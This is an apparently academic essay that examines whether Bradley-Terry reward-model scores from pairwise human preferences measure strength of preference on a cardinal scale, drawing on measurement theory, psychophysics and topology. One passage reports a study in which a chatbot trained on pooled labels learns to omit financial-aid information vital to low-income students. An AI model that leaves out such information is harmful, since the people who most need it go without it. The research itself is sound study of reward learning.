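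People could easily violate the quadruple condition. *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* (Ryan, 2019) gives an example in which each option has a quality between 0 and 1, and a person distinguishes good options more reliably than bad ones. They choose the better of two options with probability ½ + ½q²(q − q′), where q is the quality of the better option and q′ that of the worse. Let A, B, C and D have qualities 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0. The person chooses A over B and C over D equally often, 56 percent of the time. By the quadruple condition, they should also choose A over C as often as B over D, but the rates are 75 and 83 percent. If we convert these rates to logistic score differences and add them, A is 1.35 above D by way of C and 1.87 above D by way of B. Another link function would not help, since both routes include a 56 percent step and their other steps differ. The person's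 preference order is consistent, and a network trained on their choices could rank all four options correctly, but its score differences could not match all the rates.

The second condition, solvability, requires a rich enough set of alternatives. If people choose a over b at one rate and a over c at a lower rate, then for every rate in between (excluding 0 and 1), they must choose a over some alternative e at exactly that rate. Solvability lets us build the scale as we did for Anna's days of leave, with equal choice rates in place of equal gains. Davidson and Marschak call c a stochastic midpoint between a and b if people choose a over c as often as c over b.

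Dana Scott showed in 1964 that the quadruple condition does not by itself guarantee a utility function in Davidson and Marschak's sense. Solvability isn't necessary for one to exist. In Ryan's example, a person choosing between two different amounts between 0 and 1 picks the larger with a probability of three quarters plus a quarter of the gap. No amount is chosen over another 60 percent of the time, so solvability fails, but the amounts themselves are such a utility function.

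Davidson and Marschak note that under Debreu's conditions the utility function is unique up to a linear transformation, which gives a cardinal scale. The theorem uses only the order of the choice rates, not the logistic curve. Someone who had built the scale could then plot the choice rates against the utility differences to find the shape of the curve.

Davidson and Marschak had to exclude choices that people always make the same way. Someone who always takes six cents over five cents also always takes thousands of dollars over nothing. Both choice rates are 1, so under the definition the two differences in utility are equal, a result Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd". They suggested an exception for such pairs but did not work out the axioms it would require.

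### What the link function contributes

Without enough midpoints, the order of the choice rates only partly determines the distances between scores, and the choice of link function determines the rest. The Thurstone–Mosteller model assumes normally distributed disturbances, so it uses the cumulative normal distribution instead of the logistic curve. The table converts three choice rates to score differences under both links and under a straight line, where the rate is one half plus the difference.

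| Link function | 76% | 95% | 99.9% | Second difference ÷ first | Third difference ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.15 | 2.94 | 6.91 | 2.55 | 5.99 |
| Normal | 0.71 | 1.64 | 3.09 | 2.33 | 4.38 |
| Straight line | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.499 | 1.73 | 1.92 |

The three links put the differences in the same order but give different ratios between them, and changing the unit cannot make the ratios match. The discrepancy between the logistic and the normal is modest at 95 percent and large at 99.9 percent, where the curves are nearly flat and a small change in the rate greatly changes the score.

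Data could in principle show which link fits better. If labellers choose A over B 88 percent of the time and B over C 73 percent of the time, the logistic link predicts that they will choose A over C 95.2 percent of the time, and the normal link predicts 96.3 percent. But telling these predictions apart would take well over a thousand judgements of A against C, even if the other two rates were known exactly.

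*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) learns the link function from the data. The method first fits the scores with a fixed link function, such as the logistic curve. It then alternates between fitting the best curve that never falls, with the scores held constant, and refitting the scores to that curve. Neither step increases the training error. In tests on synthetic data and on results from Premier League football, Major League Baseball and professional tennis, the method could improve both the predicted win rates and the rankings. So the logistic curve is not always the best description of paired comparisons, at least in sport.

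However, learning the curve makes the scores harder to interpret. The fitted curve can have flat stretches, where unequal score differences imply the same win rate. Yamasaki therefore recommends ranking players by the sum of their predicted win rates against all the others instead of by their scores. With finitely many players, one can also change the scores slightly, keep all the differences in the same order, and redraw the curve to fit equally well. The logistic assumption removes this freedom, so part of the precision of a reward model's distances comes from the assumption.

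### What noisy comparisons reveal

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out how much comparisons could reveal with unlimited data. An agent moves from state to state and receives a reward at each step, and people compare stretches of its behaviour. The return of a stretch is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A noisy labeller follows the Bradley–Terry formula with returns in place of scores (the paper calls this Boltzmann noise). A noiseless labeller always picks the stretch with the higher return.

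Their Theorem 3.8 covers a noisy labeller who compares stretches of any length, including the empty stretch, whose return is zero. These comparisons determine the reward of every possible step exactly, because the empty stretch fixes the zero and the known noise level fixes the unit. In Theorem 3.9 the labeller compares only complete runs from a starting state. These comparisons determine the rewards only up to changes that add the same constant to the return of every run, and they do not constrain the rewards of unreachable steps at all. A reward model has a corresponding constant for each prompt, because labellers do not compare answers across prompts.

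Theorem 3.10 bounds what a noiseless labeller's comparisons can determine about the rewards. They never determine the unit. In some environments, any transformation that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero also leaves the comparisons unchanged. In others, the steps combine in so many ways that the order of the summed rewards determines the individual rewards up to the unit. Suppes and Winet similarly used additively separable utility to derive an order of utility differences from choices between pairs of appliances. A reward model that scores each answer as a whole has no such sums, so error-free labels determine only the order of its scores.

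The noisy labeller is thus more informative than the flawless one, because the noisy labeller's error rate depends on the difference in return. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not provide cardinal information. For example, if a labeller picks the better answer 90 percent of the time however large the gap, the choice rates contain only the preference order. A network trained on these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss would still produce score differences of various sizes, because no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and A above C all by the same amount.

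No simple formula is likely to describe human error exactly. An algorithm that infers people's goals from demonstrations needs a model of how behaviour depends on reward, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect every such model to be at least partly wrong. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. Comparisons are a different kind of data, but the Bradley–Terry formula likewise models how they depend on reward.

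### One judgement per pair

With unlimited data, labellers would judge every pair many times. Preference datasets usually contain one judgement of each pair, as Whitfill and Slocum pointed out, so the observed preference rate for any pair is either 0 or 100 percent. The network produces intermediate probabilities by generalising across pairs it treats as similar.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs, each with a detailed answer and a brief one, and labellers choose the detailed answer in 730 of them. A network that responds only to the amount of detail will learn a score difference of about 1. Now suppose 600 of the prompts ask for an explanation, and labellers choose the detailed answer for 570 of them. The other 400 ask for a quick fact, and labellers choose the detailed answer for 160. A network that also responds to the type of prompt will learn a difference of about 2.9 for explanations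 and −0.4 for quick facts. Both networks learn from the same labels, but the distances differ because only the second network takes the type of prompt into account.

The choice rate implied by a score difference may not match how often any person or group would choose one answer over the other. The rate is taken across different pairs of answers, so it reflects real differences between pairs that the network fails to distinguish, as well as labellers' mistakes and disagreements. This makes it hard to treat the unit of score as an amount of human noise, since some of the noise may come from the network's failure to distinguish those pairs.

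### Scores that grow without limit

If a network can rank every training pair as labelled, its training data look like the work of an error-free labeller. The loss on a correctly ranked pair is 0.127 at a score difference of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.00005 at 10, and it never reaches zero. Once the network ranks every pair correctly, doubling all its scores always lowers the loss, so no set of scores fits best and training pushes the differences towards infinity.

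Yamasaki cites a condition that keeps the scores of players in a tournament finite and determines the distances between them. For every way of dividing the players into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. If a player has won every match, the condition fails and that player's score can become infinite. It also fails if the members of two groups have never met, because the results then don't determine the distance between the groups. This is the case for answers to different prompts, which are never compared with each other. When each prompt has just two answers and one label, the condition also fails within every prompt, since one answer has won its only match and the other has lost it. Only the limits on what the network can distinguish then keep the scores from growing indefinitely.

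If these limits are too weak, something other than the labels has to determine the size of the differences. One candidate is regularisation, a penalty on large scores or large weights in the network. Suppose a developer trains on a single pair with one label and adds to the loss a penalty of 0.1 times the square of the score difference. The total is then smallest at a difference of about 1.2, which implies a choice rate of 76 percent. If the developer instead chooses a penalty of 0.01 times the square, the same label gives a difference of about 2.8, or 94 percent.

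The other possible source of the distances is the point at which training stops. Training for longer generally stretches some differences more than others, so it changes their ratios as well as their unit. Suppose training moves the difference for one pair ten times as fast as for another, perhaps because many other pairs in the data resemble the first. In a simple calculation where each difference follows the slope of its own loss, the two differences are 4.6 and 2.2 at an early stage, a ratio of 2.1. After a hundred times as much training, they are 9.2 and 6.9, a ratio of 1.3.

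*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* avoids infinite scores by replacing each answer's single score with probabilities over a finite list of ratings. The probability of preferring one answer to another is the chance that a rating drawn for the first is higher than a rating drawn for the second. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of the continuous version in which quality follows a Gumbel distribution. Training still moves chosen answers towards the top rating and rejected answers towards the bottom one. An optional second step uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to keep each answer in the matching part of the list.

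The method improved accuracy by 2.9 to 7.4 percent over earlier reward models on standard benchmarks. Such accuracy depends largely on which answer scores higher, so it is no evidence about the distances between scores. The basic loss uses only the order of the ratings, so relabeling 1, 2, 3 as 1, 2, 10 would leave the loss unchanged. Anyone who averages the ratings into a single score therefore has to decide how far apart they are.

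## Do choice frequencies measure strength of preference?

Even if labellers judged every pair of answers so many times that we knew each choice rate exactly, ranking the pairs by choice rate could give a different order from ranking them by strength of preference.

### Fechner's assumption

The idea that the two rankings agree comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. Gustav Fechner founded the field in the nineteenth century. An experimenter can't measure how heavy a weight feels but can count how often a person picks out the heavier of two weights. If someone can tell 103 grams from 100 in three trials out of four, and 206 grams from 200 equally often, Fechner assumed that the two steps are equal increases in felt heaviness, although the second is twice as many grams. Davidson and Marschak quote the idea as an adage, "equally often noticed differences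 are equal", with an exception for differences that people always or never notice. Fechner is also known for a law that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. According to *Fechnerian Scaling* (2021), he accepted the assumption but did not derive the law from it, contrary to what commentators have long believed.

For preferences, the exception in the adage covers people like Anna, who always takes the job with more paid leave.

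The exception may not apply to the two corrections that Whitfill and Slocum compare, one fixing an obvious spelling error and the other fixing dangerous medical advice. If labellers choose the corrected answer 99 percent of the time in both cases, Fechner's assumption implies that the two preferences are equally strong, although the medical correction matters far more.

The choice rates could even put the two corrections in the wrong order. A labeller without medical training might miss the dangerous advice often enough to pick the corrected answer only 90 percent of the time, but pick the answer with corrected spelling 97 percent of the time. The fitted score differences would be 2.2 for the medical correction and 3.5 for the spelling correction. The choice rates in this example mostly measure how easy each error is to see, so training the labeller to recognise bad medical advice would raise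 the first difference without changing anyone's view of how much the advice matters.

### Pairs that are equally hard to judge

Fechner's assumption is more plausible for pairs that are about equally hard to judge. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a model that makes this condition explicit:

P(A over B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B)).

Here u is utility, F is a link function, and d(A, B) measures how different the two options are and so how hard they are to compare. If d is the same for every pair, it only changes the unit of utility, and a higher choice rate always means a larger utility difference. If d varies, a high rate can come from a large utility difference or from an easy comparison.

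Choice frequencies can change even when the difference being judged stays the same. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Edward Russo, which He and Natenzon describe, prison inmates in Michigan saw pairs of rectangles and picked the one with the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates chose it 85 percent of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67 percent of the time over the one with a different shape. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to each pair separately would turn these rates into score differences of 1.73 and 0.71, although the difference in area was the same.

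Preferences can behave the same way. In an example that He and Natenzon trace to the statistician Leonard Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. A shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle but still can't decide between it and the pony. If choice rates depended only on utility differences, the child would choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony as reliably as over the first bicycle.

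Pairs of texts differ in difficulty for similar reasons. A labeller can compare two one-line answers at a glance but may lose track of two long reports, and checking two proofs takes skill that some labellers lack. Two drafts of the same poem are easier to compare than a poem and an essay, because the labeller can ignore everything the drafts share. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) analyses models with a single parameter for the difficulty of a choice, in which greater difficulty makes choices more random but doesn't change which option people choose more often. So if a pair of reports is twice as hard to judge as a pair of one-line answers, a utility difference of 4 between the reports produces the same 88 percent choice rate as a difference of 2 between the answers. The score difference still has the right sign for both pairs.

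Unequal difficulty also undermines inferences about pairs that nobody has compared. *Time will tell* (2018) points out that under Fechner's assumption, if people choose A over C more often than they choose B over C, then A is better than B. By the same reasoning, the differently shaped rectangle should be larger than the similarly shaped one, because the inmates chose it over the largest more often. But the two had equal areas, and the inmates chose each half the time when they saw them together. A reward model relies on such indirect comparisons whenever it scores answers that labellers never saw side by side.

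We can test for unequal difficulty without knowing anyone's utilities. If choice rates depend only on the options' positions on one scale, they must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, as *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains. This condition requires that if people choose A over B and B over C at least half the time, they choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. A review of experiments cited by He and Natenzon found frequent violations. They prove that their model fits choice rates over finitely many options exactly when those rates satisfy a weaker condition, moderate transitivity. This requires only that the rate for A over C exceed the lower of the two rates, unless all three are equal.

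Their model describes choices better but gives much less information about strength of preference. If difficulty can vary, many other sets of utilities produce the same three choice rates as the scores 3, 1 and 0 for answers A, B and C.

| Utilities of A, B, C | Difficulty of A–B, B–C, A–C | Gain of A over B ÷ gain of B over C |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1.67 | 4 |
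| 2, 1, 0 | 0.5, 1, 0.67 | 1 |
| 2.2, 1.2, 0 | 0.5, 1.2, 0.73 | 0.83 |

He and Natenzon require d to behave like a distance, so no entry in the middle column may exceed the sum of the other two in its row. Even with this constraint and a fixed logistic curve, the ratio can be anything from 0.8 to 8. So we can't tell which of the two gains is larger, even if we know the three rates exactly.

He and Natenzon interpret the whole ratio, utility difference divided by difficulty, as strength of preference. In that sense choice frequencies do measure strength, but the child would then strongly prefer the bell and have almost no preference between the bicycle and the pony. The utility difference alone corresponds to how much better one option is than another.

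The defence still supports a cardinal reading of scores, but only within groups of similar pairs. Social scientists already use scores in roughly this way when they measure a single attribute of texts. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) uses 9,489 human comparisons of how negative 935 campaign advertisements were about the opponent. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons and uses the resulting scores as the reference scale for judging language models' ratings. Labellers who attend to one attribute face fewer trade-offs, so it is more reasonable to assume that all pairs are equally hard to compare than it would be for overall quality. This is still an assumption, and pairs can also be too similar for choice rates to vary at all, as Anna's jobs are.

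### Many labellers, one score

Preference datasets usually combine many people's labels, so disagreement between people also affects the distances between scores.

Suppose 70 percent of labellers slightly prefer A and 30 percent strongly prefer B, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer. Labellers then choose A 70 percent of the time, so the fitted score difference is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of A. The difference would still be about 0.85 if the majority barely cared and the minority found A intolerable.

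If each labeller's choices are noisy, strength of preference somewhat affects the pooled rate. The table assumes that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities and these utilities are comparable between people.

| Majority's preference for A | Minority's preference for B | Average of A's utility minus B's | Rate for A | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 65.2% | 0.63 |
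| 2 | 10 | −1.60 | 61.7% | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 5 | −1.36 | 38.7% | −0.46 |
| 0.2 | 50 | −14.86 | 38.5% | −0.47 |

In the second row, the fitted difference favours A although B is better on average. In the last two rows, the minority's preference becomes ten times as strong, but the fitted difference hardly changes, because a person who already chooses B almost every time can't choose it much more often.

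Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the labeller's identity as one kind of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a programme for students from low-income families. Training on pooled labels teaches the chatbot to leave out the grant, even though knowing about it may determine whether the minority can afford college.

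They prove that with unlimited data, and with every pair compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average rate of winning against the others. Each person in effect adds to an answer's count the share of answers they rank below it. If someone already ranks the Pell Grant information first, its count is therefore no higher when the information is vital to them.

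The Borda count also makes the score difference between two answers depend on the other answers in the data. Suppose 60 percent of labellers rank A first, B second and C third, while 40 percent rank B first, C second and A third. If labellers compare only A and B, the fitted scores put A ahead by 0.41. If they compare all three pairs equally often, A wins 60 percent of its comparisons and B wins 70 percent, so the fitted scores put B ahead by 0.31, although no labeller's preferences have changed. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that labellers under this rule can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In this example, the majority could give A the highest score by pretending to prefer C to B.

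Scores learned from different people's pooled comparisons rank answers by average utility if people's departures from that average are independent and identically distributed across answers, and their distribution is not too unusual. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can always recover even the order of the average utilities from such comparisons, however many there are.

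They also tested a case where the hidden context was the instruction given to labellers. Labellers had been told to pick the more helpful response in one half of a public dataset and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher for 25 percent of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots, compared with 4 percent for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 52 percent for one trained only on the helpfulness labels. The combined model's scores put both criteria on one scale, but no labeller had been asked how much helpfulness is worth a given amount of harm.

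Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility pooling can cost. They describe the usual reward model as the utility of a "mythical user" who best explains everybody's labels. Even if every real user follows the Bradley–Terry model, with only one comparison from each of them every method can fall short of the best achievable average utility. In the worst case it falls short by a factor of at least

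(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

where utilities run from 0 to 1 and β measures how sharply choices respond to them. At β = 1, a user picks the best possible answer over the worst only 73 percent of the time, and the factor is 1.08. At β = 5 the user does so 99 percent of the time, and the factor is 2.5. The logistic curve is almost straight over the short range of differences that β = 1 allows, so averaging people's choice rates is nearly the same as averaging their utilities. At β = 5 the curve flattens towards its ends and hides strong preferences. The result presupposes utilities that we can compare between people, which Frisch's axioms do not provide.

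In practice reward models do not reliably reproduce even the pooled rates. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that labellers' preferences diverged on 39 percent of pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in another. Most of the disagreements they analysed came from differences in taste or unclear prompts rather than mistakes. A model that tracked choice rates would give disputed pairs small score differences, but the standard models they trained gave them differences about as large as those for agreed pairs, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority vote. One large public reward model gave its favoured answer an average probability of 84 percent where labellers agreed on a preference, and still gave it 76 percent where most of them had called the pair a tie.

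Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest defining each label as a share of people. The labelling instructions would define "slightly better" to mean that 75 percent of the population would prefer the answer. This gives the label a clear numerical meaning and a target score difference of about 1.1. But a labeller who expects everyone to slightly prefer an answer for its better punctuation could not then label it "slightly better".

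### Near certainty

One could still defend Fechner's assumption for the spelling and medical corrections by arguing that their choice rates only look equal. Perhaps people choose the corrected spelling 99 percent of the time and the corrected medical advice 99.9999 percent of the time. The score differences would then be 4.6 and 13.8, so measuring the rates exactly would reveal the difference in importance.

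Rates this close to certainty also depend on things other than preference. If labellers press the wrong button once in 200 judgements, no rate can exceed 99.5 percent and no fitted score difference can exceed about 5.3, however strong the preference. Small changes in carelessness then have large effects. When a rate rises from 98 to 99.5 percent, a change of 15 labels in a thousand, the difference grows by 1.4, from 3.9 to 5.3. The same rise from 50 percent adds only 0.06.

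Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show how such errors spread to other pairs. Suppose people choose A over C 99 percent of the time and C over B 2 percent of the time, and nobody has compared A with B. Two reward models learn the second rate exactly, but one puts the first at 99.99 percent and the other at 98.01 percent, both within about one percentage point of the data. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first model predicts that people choose A over B 99.5 percent of the time, and the second predicts 50 percent. They prove that predictions can be arbitrarily sensitive in this way under any smooth, symmetric link function that rises towards 100 percent without reaching it, so replacing the logistic curve with the normal one would not help.

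They looked for the same effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, which they trained directly on preferences between dogs, cats and birds. In every dataset the first animal beat the second in 99 percent of the examples. They varied how often the second beat the third and left out all comparisons of the first with the third. Fairly small changes in the data could move the trained model's preference on the omitted pair from near 0 to near 100 percent. Some of the large jumps were not where the theory predicted. The researchers tentatively attributed these to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training.

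Xu and Kankanhalli suggest collecting rankings of three or more options, which makes predictions less sensitive but costs more. With pairwise data, they see a choice between modelling near-certain preferences faithfully, which makes predictions more sensitive, and deliberately weakening those preferences. Capping score differences at 4 would make scores steadier, but the spelling correction and the medical correction would then both have a difference of 4.

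## Does the theorem apply when the alternatives are texts?

Choice frequencies do not provide a complete difference order over the answers to a prompt, but suppose labellers could give one, like Anna's over amounts of leave. Whether a cardinal scale follows would then depend on the set of answers, which the measurable utility theorem assumes is connected and topologically separable. The set of texts is trivially separable, but it is not connected.

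### Counting texts

A language model builds texts from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer, the number of possible answers is finite, about 10^4,699. Without a limit on length there are infinitely many texts, but the set is still countable, because we can number all the texts of one token, then all those of two, and so on.

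The set of texts is therefore topologically separable, since it is its own countable subset that comes arbitrarily close to every text.

Whether a set is connected depends on its topology, which specifies the subsets that count as open. Roughly, a set is open if it contains everything sufficiently close to each of its members. We can measure closeness between texts by counting the characters we must change to turn one into the other. Any two different texts are then at least one change apart, so each text is an open set by itself, and so is every collection of texts. This is called the discrete topology. The set of answers then splits into two non-empty open parts, the answers that mention Paris and the answers that don't, so it is not connected.

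Another topology might work better, perhaps one based on similarity of meaning. The set of texts is connected if only the empty set and the whole set are open, but the theorem also needs a continuous preference order, since Caldini shows that consistency (A1) and closedness (A3) imply one. Continuity requires that for every text y, the texts better than y form an open set, and so do the texts worse than y. Neither set contains y, so in that topology both must be empty, which means the labeller finds all texts equally good.

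### Why no topology makes texts connected

Every other topology fails too, because the texts split into two non-empty open parts whenever a labeller's preference order is continuous and ranks at least one text above another.

The split is easy to find if some text A is better than some text B with nothing ranked strictly between them. The texts better than B form an open set that contains A, and the texts worse than A form an open set that contains B. Every text belongs to exactly one of these sets, because a text that is not better than B must be worse than A, and a text in both sets would rank strictly between A and B. A finite set of texts always contains such a pair, so this proves the result for answers of bounded length.

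If texts can be any length, there may always be another text ranked between any two that differ in rank. Suppose Anna ranks written job offers by days of leave, each stated as a fraction, such as 12 3/7. Between any two different offers there is always another. But no fraction equals the square root of 150, which is about 12.25, so every offer is either below or above that amount. Both parts are open. Each offer in the lower part is worse than some other offer in that part, so the lower part is a union of sets of the form "worse than this offer". These sets are open, so their union is too. The same reasoning works for the upper part. An employer could fill this hole by writing "the square root of 150 days", but other holes would remain because there are uncountably many amounts and only countably many texts.

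We can find such a hole in any countable order that has no neighbouring ranks. We number the texts and start with any two of different rank. Next we choose a closer pair, strictly between those two, such that text 1 ranks below both or above both. Such a pair always exists because at least four texts of different rank lie between the first two, and text 1 cannot lie within the spans of both the lower two and the upper two. We then choose a still closer pair that excludes text 2 in the same way, and so on. Every text eventually falls below the lower member of some pair or above the upper member of some pair. These two groups are open and non-empty, and they don't overlap because every lower member ranks below every upper member.

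Wakker gives a shorter argument. A continuous function on a connected set is either constant or takes every value in some interval. An interval contains uncountably many numbers, but a function on a countable set takes only countably many values, so a continuous function on a countable connected set must be constant.

Connectedness is therefore a substantive assumption about the alternatives, and it also restricts preferences. *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* (Khan and Uyanık, 2018) discusses David Schmeidler's 1971 theorem that, on a connected set, any transitive and continuous preference order with at least one strict preference is complete. Someone with such preferences over amounts of leave can therefore compare any two amounts. Texts don't form a connected set, so a labeller's preferences over them can meet the theorem's other conditions and still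 leave undecided whether a poem is better than a proof. Completeness needs separate evidence when the alternatives are texts.

### Missing steps and midpoints

Köbberling and Wakker, quoted in *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık, 2022), hold that the main empirical meaning of continuity on a connected set is solvability. Solvability means that some alternative exists that makes a comparison an exact tie. Shapley's construction relies on such ties whenever the measurer asks for the next equal step or for a midpoint.

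Anna's written offers can lack both a midpoint and a further gain equal to an earlier one, even though another offer always ranks between any two. By her formula, the midpoint between 1 day and 2 days of leave is ((1 + √2)/2)², or about 1.457 days. The amount that improves on 2 days by as much as 1 day improves on no leave is (√2 + 1)², or about 5.83 days. Neither exact amount can be written as a fraction, so no offer states either one.

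Ordinary answers raise a more basic problem because there may be no midpoint between them. Suppose a user asks which of two mushrooms is edible. The measurer needs an answer that the labeller judges to be exactly halfway between naming the edible one and naming the poisonous one. "I can't tell" probably ranks between them, as do various answers with "probably" or "almost certainly", but perhaps none of these is exactly halfway.

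Economists can treat money as continuous with little harm, even though it comes in whole cents, because a cent is tiny compared with the gains they want to measure. To treat texts the same way, we would need to know that some text always lies close to the required midpoint. Having many texts does not guarantee this, since a billion rewordings of "eat the poisonous one" would leave the gap as wide as before. But connectedness is sufficient but not necessary for a unique scale, so a particular set of texts may still contain the steps needed for one.

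### What closedness no longer excludes

Closedness (A3) restricts comparisons of gains only where a sequence of alternatives approaches a limit. In the discrete topology, a sequence approaches a text only if every term from some point on is that text. Every difference order on texts therefore satisfies A3.

It would otherwise have excluded people for whom one consideration outranks any amount of another. Consider an editor who rates answers about a medicine by whether they contain a dangerous error and how many useful examples they give. To compare two gains, she looks first at the change in errors, and looks at the change in examples only if the first is equal. Each extra example is an equally large gain to her, but removing the error is a larger gain than adding any number of examples. Her difference order is complete and transitive, and it satisfies consistency and crossover. But no measurable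 utility can represent it, because if an example is worth 1, removing the error has to be worth more than every whole number, and no real number is that large.

With texts of unlimited length, the scale can fail to exist even when every axiom holds. A reward model could still rank the editor's answers correctly by scoring an answer with n examples at n/(n + 1) and adding 1 if the answer has no dangerous error. But the hundredth example would then raise the score far less than the first, although she finds them equal gains.

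If both considerations varied continuously, such a ranking would violate continuity. Ghosh and colleagues rank points in the plane by their first coordinate and use the second only to break ties. The point (1/3, 0) then ranks above (0, 1) and below (1/2, 1). But no point on the straight line from (0, 1) to (1/2, 1) is exactly as good as (1/3, 0), because the points before (1/3, 1) rank below it, while (1/3, 1) and the points after it rank above it.

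Limiting the length of answers restores the measurable utility but does not determine the distances between its values. If no answer can contain more than 100 examples, the editor's judgements fit any scale on which removing the error is worth more than 200 examples, whether 201 or a million.

### The continuum inside the network

A reward model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and computes its score from these vectors. Vectors do form a connected and separable space, so we might hope to apply the theorem to them instead of to texts. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that if the components of a standard language model are smooth enough, its final vector is a real-analytic function of its input vectors. This is a stronger property than continuity, because a power series must describe the function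 around every point. The scoring formula of a reward model built on such a network therefore also applies to all the vectors between those of one text and those of another.

The theorem, however, starts from a person's preference order and difference order, and people can judge only the points that correspond to texts. Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that different prompts almost certainly receive different final vectors, and they found no two prompts with the same vector in billions of tests on six language models. Each text therefore has its own vector. If the length of the texts is limited, these vectors form a finite set of separate points, which is as disconnected as the set of texts.

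Language models do respond to inputs that lie between texts. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) extended the formula of several models so that a token could count for less than one full position. They gave Llama 3 a sentence that repeats the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentions. As they shortened the tokens, the model's top answer fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. They also found that a blend of two token vectors can have a meaning distinct from that of either token. But they note that people have no notion of half a token. A reward model could score an answer that contains one, but nobody could show that answer to a labeller.

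Using the network's own scores to judge these points would be circular. Suppose two texts score 0 and 8. A point between them that scores 4 looks like their midpoint. If we replace every score with its cube root, the texts score 0 and 2, and the midpoint moves to a point that originally scored 1. Both scoring functions are continuous and rank all texts in the same order, so we would need judgements of strength of preference to determine which midpoint is right.

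*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out that a model's internal values are floating-point numbers of finite precision. A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, so a vector of 4,096 such numbers can take only finitely many, and the stored vectors do not form a continuum.

### The other meaning of "separable"

Additive separability is the assumption that utility is a sum of separate contributions. It belongs to conjoint measurement, a theory developed by Debreu in 1960 and independently by Luce and the statistician John Tukey in 1964. Shapley's theorem does not assume additive separability, which is unrelated to topological separability.

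Conjoint measurement is attractive here because it can show that two gains are equal using only ordinary preferences between whole answers, without asking the labeller to compare the gains themselves. Suppose a labeller finds a clumsy answer with two correct facts exactly as good as a clear answer with one, and a clumsy answer with three exactly as good as a clear answer with two. If an answer's utility is the value of its clarity plus the value of its facts, the second and third facts each add as much utility as the change from clumsy to clear, so they are equal gains.

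The main condition is preferential independence, which means that if two answers share the same level of some attribute, changing that level in both must not change which is better. Wakker proves that if at least three attributes matter and each varies over a connected space, a complete, transitive and continuous preference order has a continuous additive utility exactly when independence holds. With two attributes, a further condition on ties is also needed.

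Answers can easily violate independence. Suppose a user asks how to back up a database, and each answer contains a script and an instruction for where to run it. A correct script is much better than a broken one if the instruction is right, but no better if the instruction names the wrong machine, because the database isn't backed up either way. The table gives one set of utilities for this case.

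| | Right instruction | Wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct script | 10 | 0 |
| Broken script | 3 | 0 |

If the scores were a sum over the parts of an answer, replacing the broken script with the correct one would add the same amount in both columns, but here it adds 7 in one and nothing in the other. No rescaling can turn them into such a sum, because the labeller prefers the correct script in one column and is indifferent in the other. The scores could still be a measurable utility, because interactions between the parts do not rule out a cardinal scale for whole answers.

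Even where independence holds, conjoint measurement needs attributes with enough levels that a change in one can be offset by a change in another. The algebraic version that Wakker favours assumes this condition, called solvability, directly. It covers some finite cases, such as three attributes with levels 1, 2 and 3, where a person ranks the combinations by the sum of their levels. But many attributes of texts have only a few levels with large jumps between them, so a change in one may have no exact offset in another.

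Gonzales analyzes the case where one attribute is like this in *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components*. To adapt his example, suppose accuracy and clarity can each contribute anything from 0 to 1, while safety has three levels that contribute 0, 4 and 9. Accuracy and clarity together contribute at most 2, so they can never make up for a lower level of safety. We could therefore replace 0, 4 and 9 with 0, 3 and 100 without changing any preference, but the second step in safety would then be more than 32 times the first instead of 1.25 times.

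### Rewards built as sums

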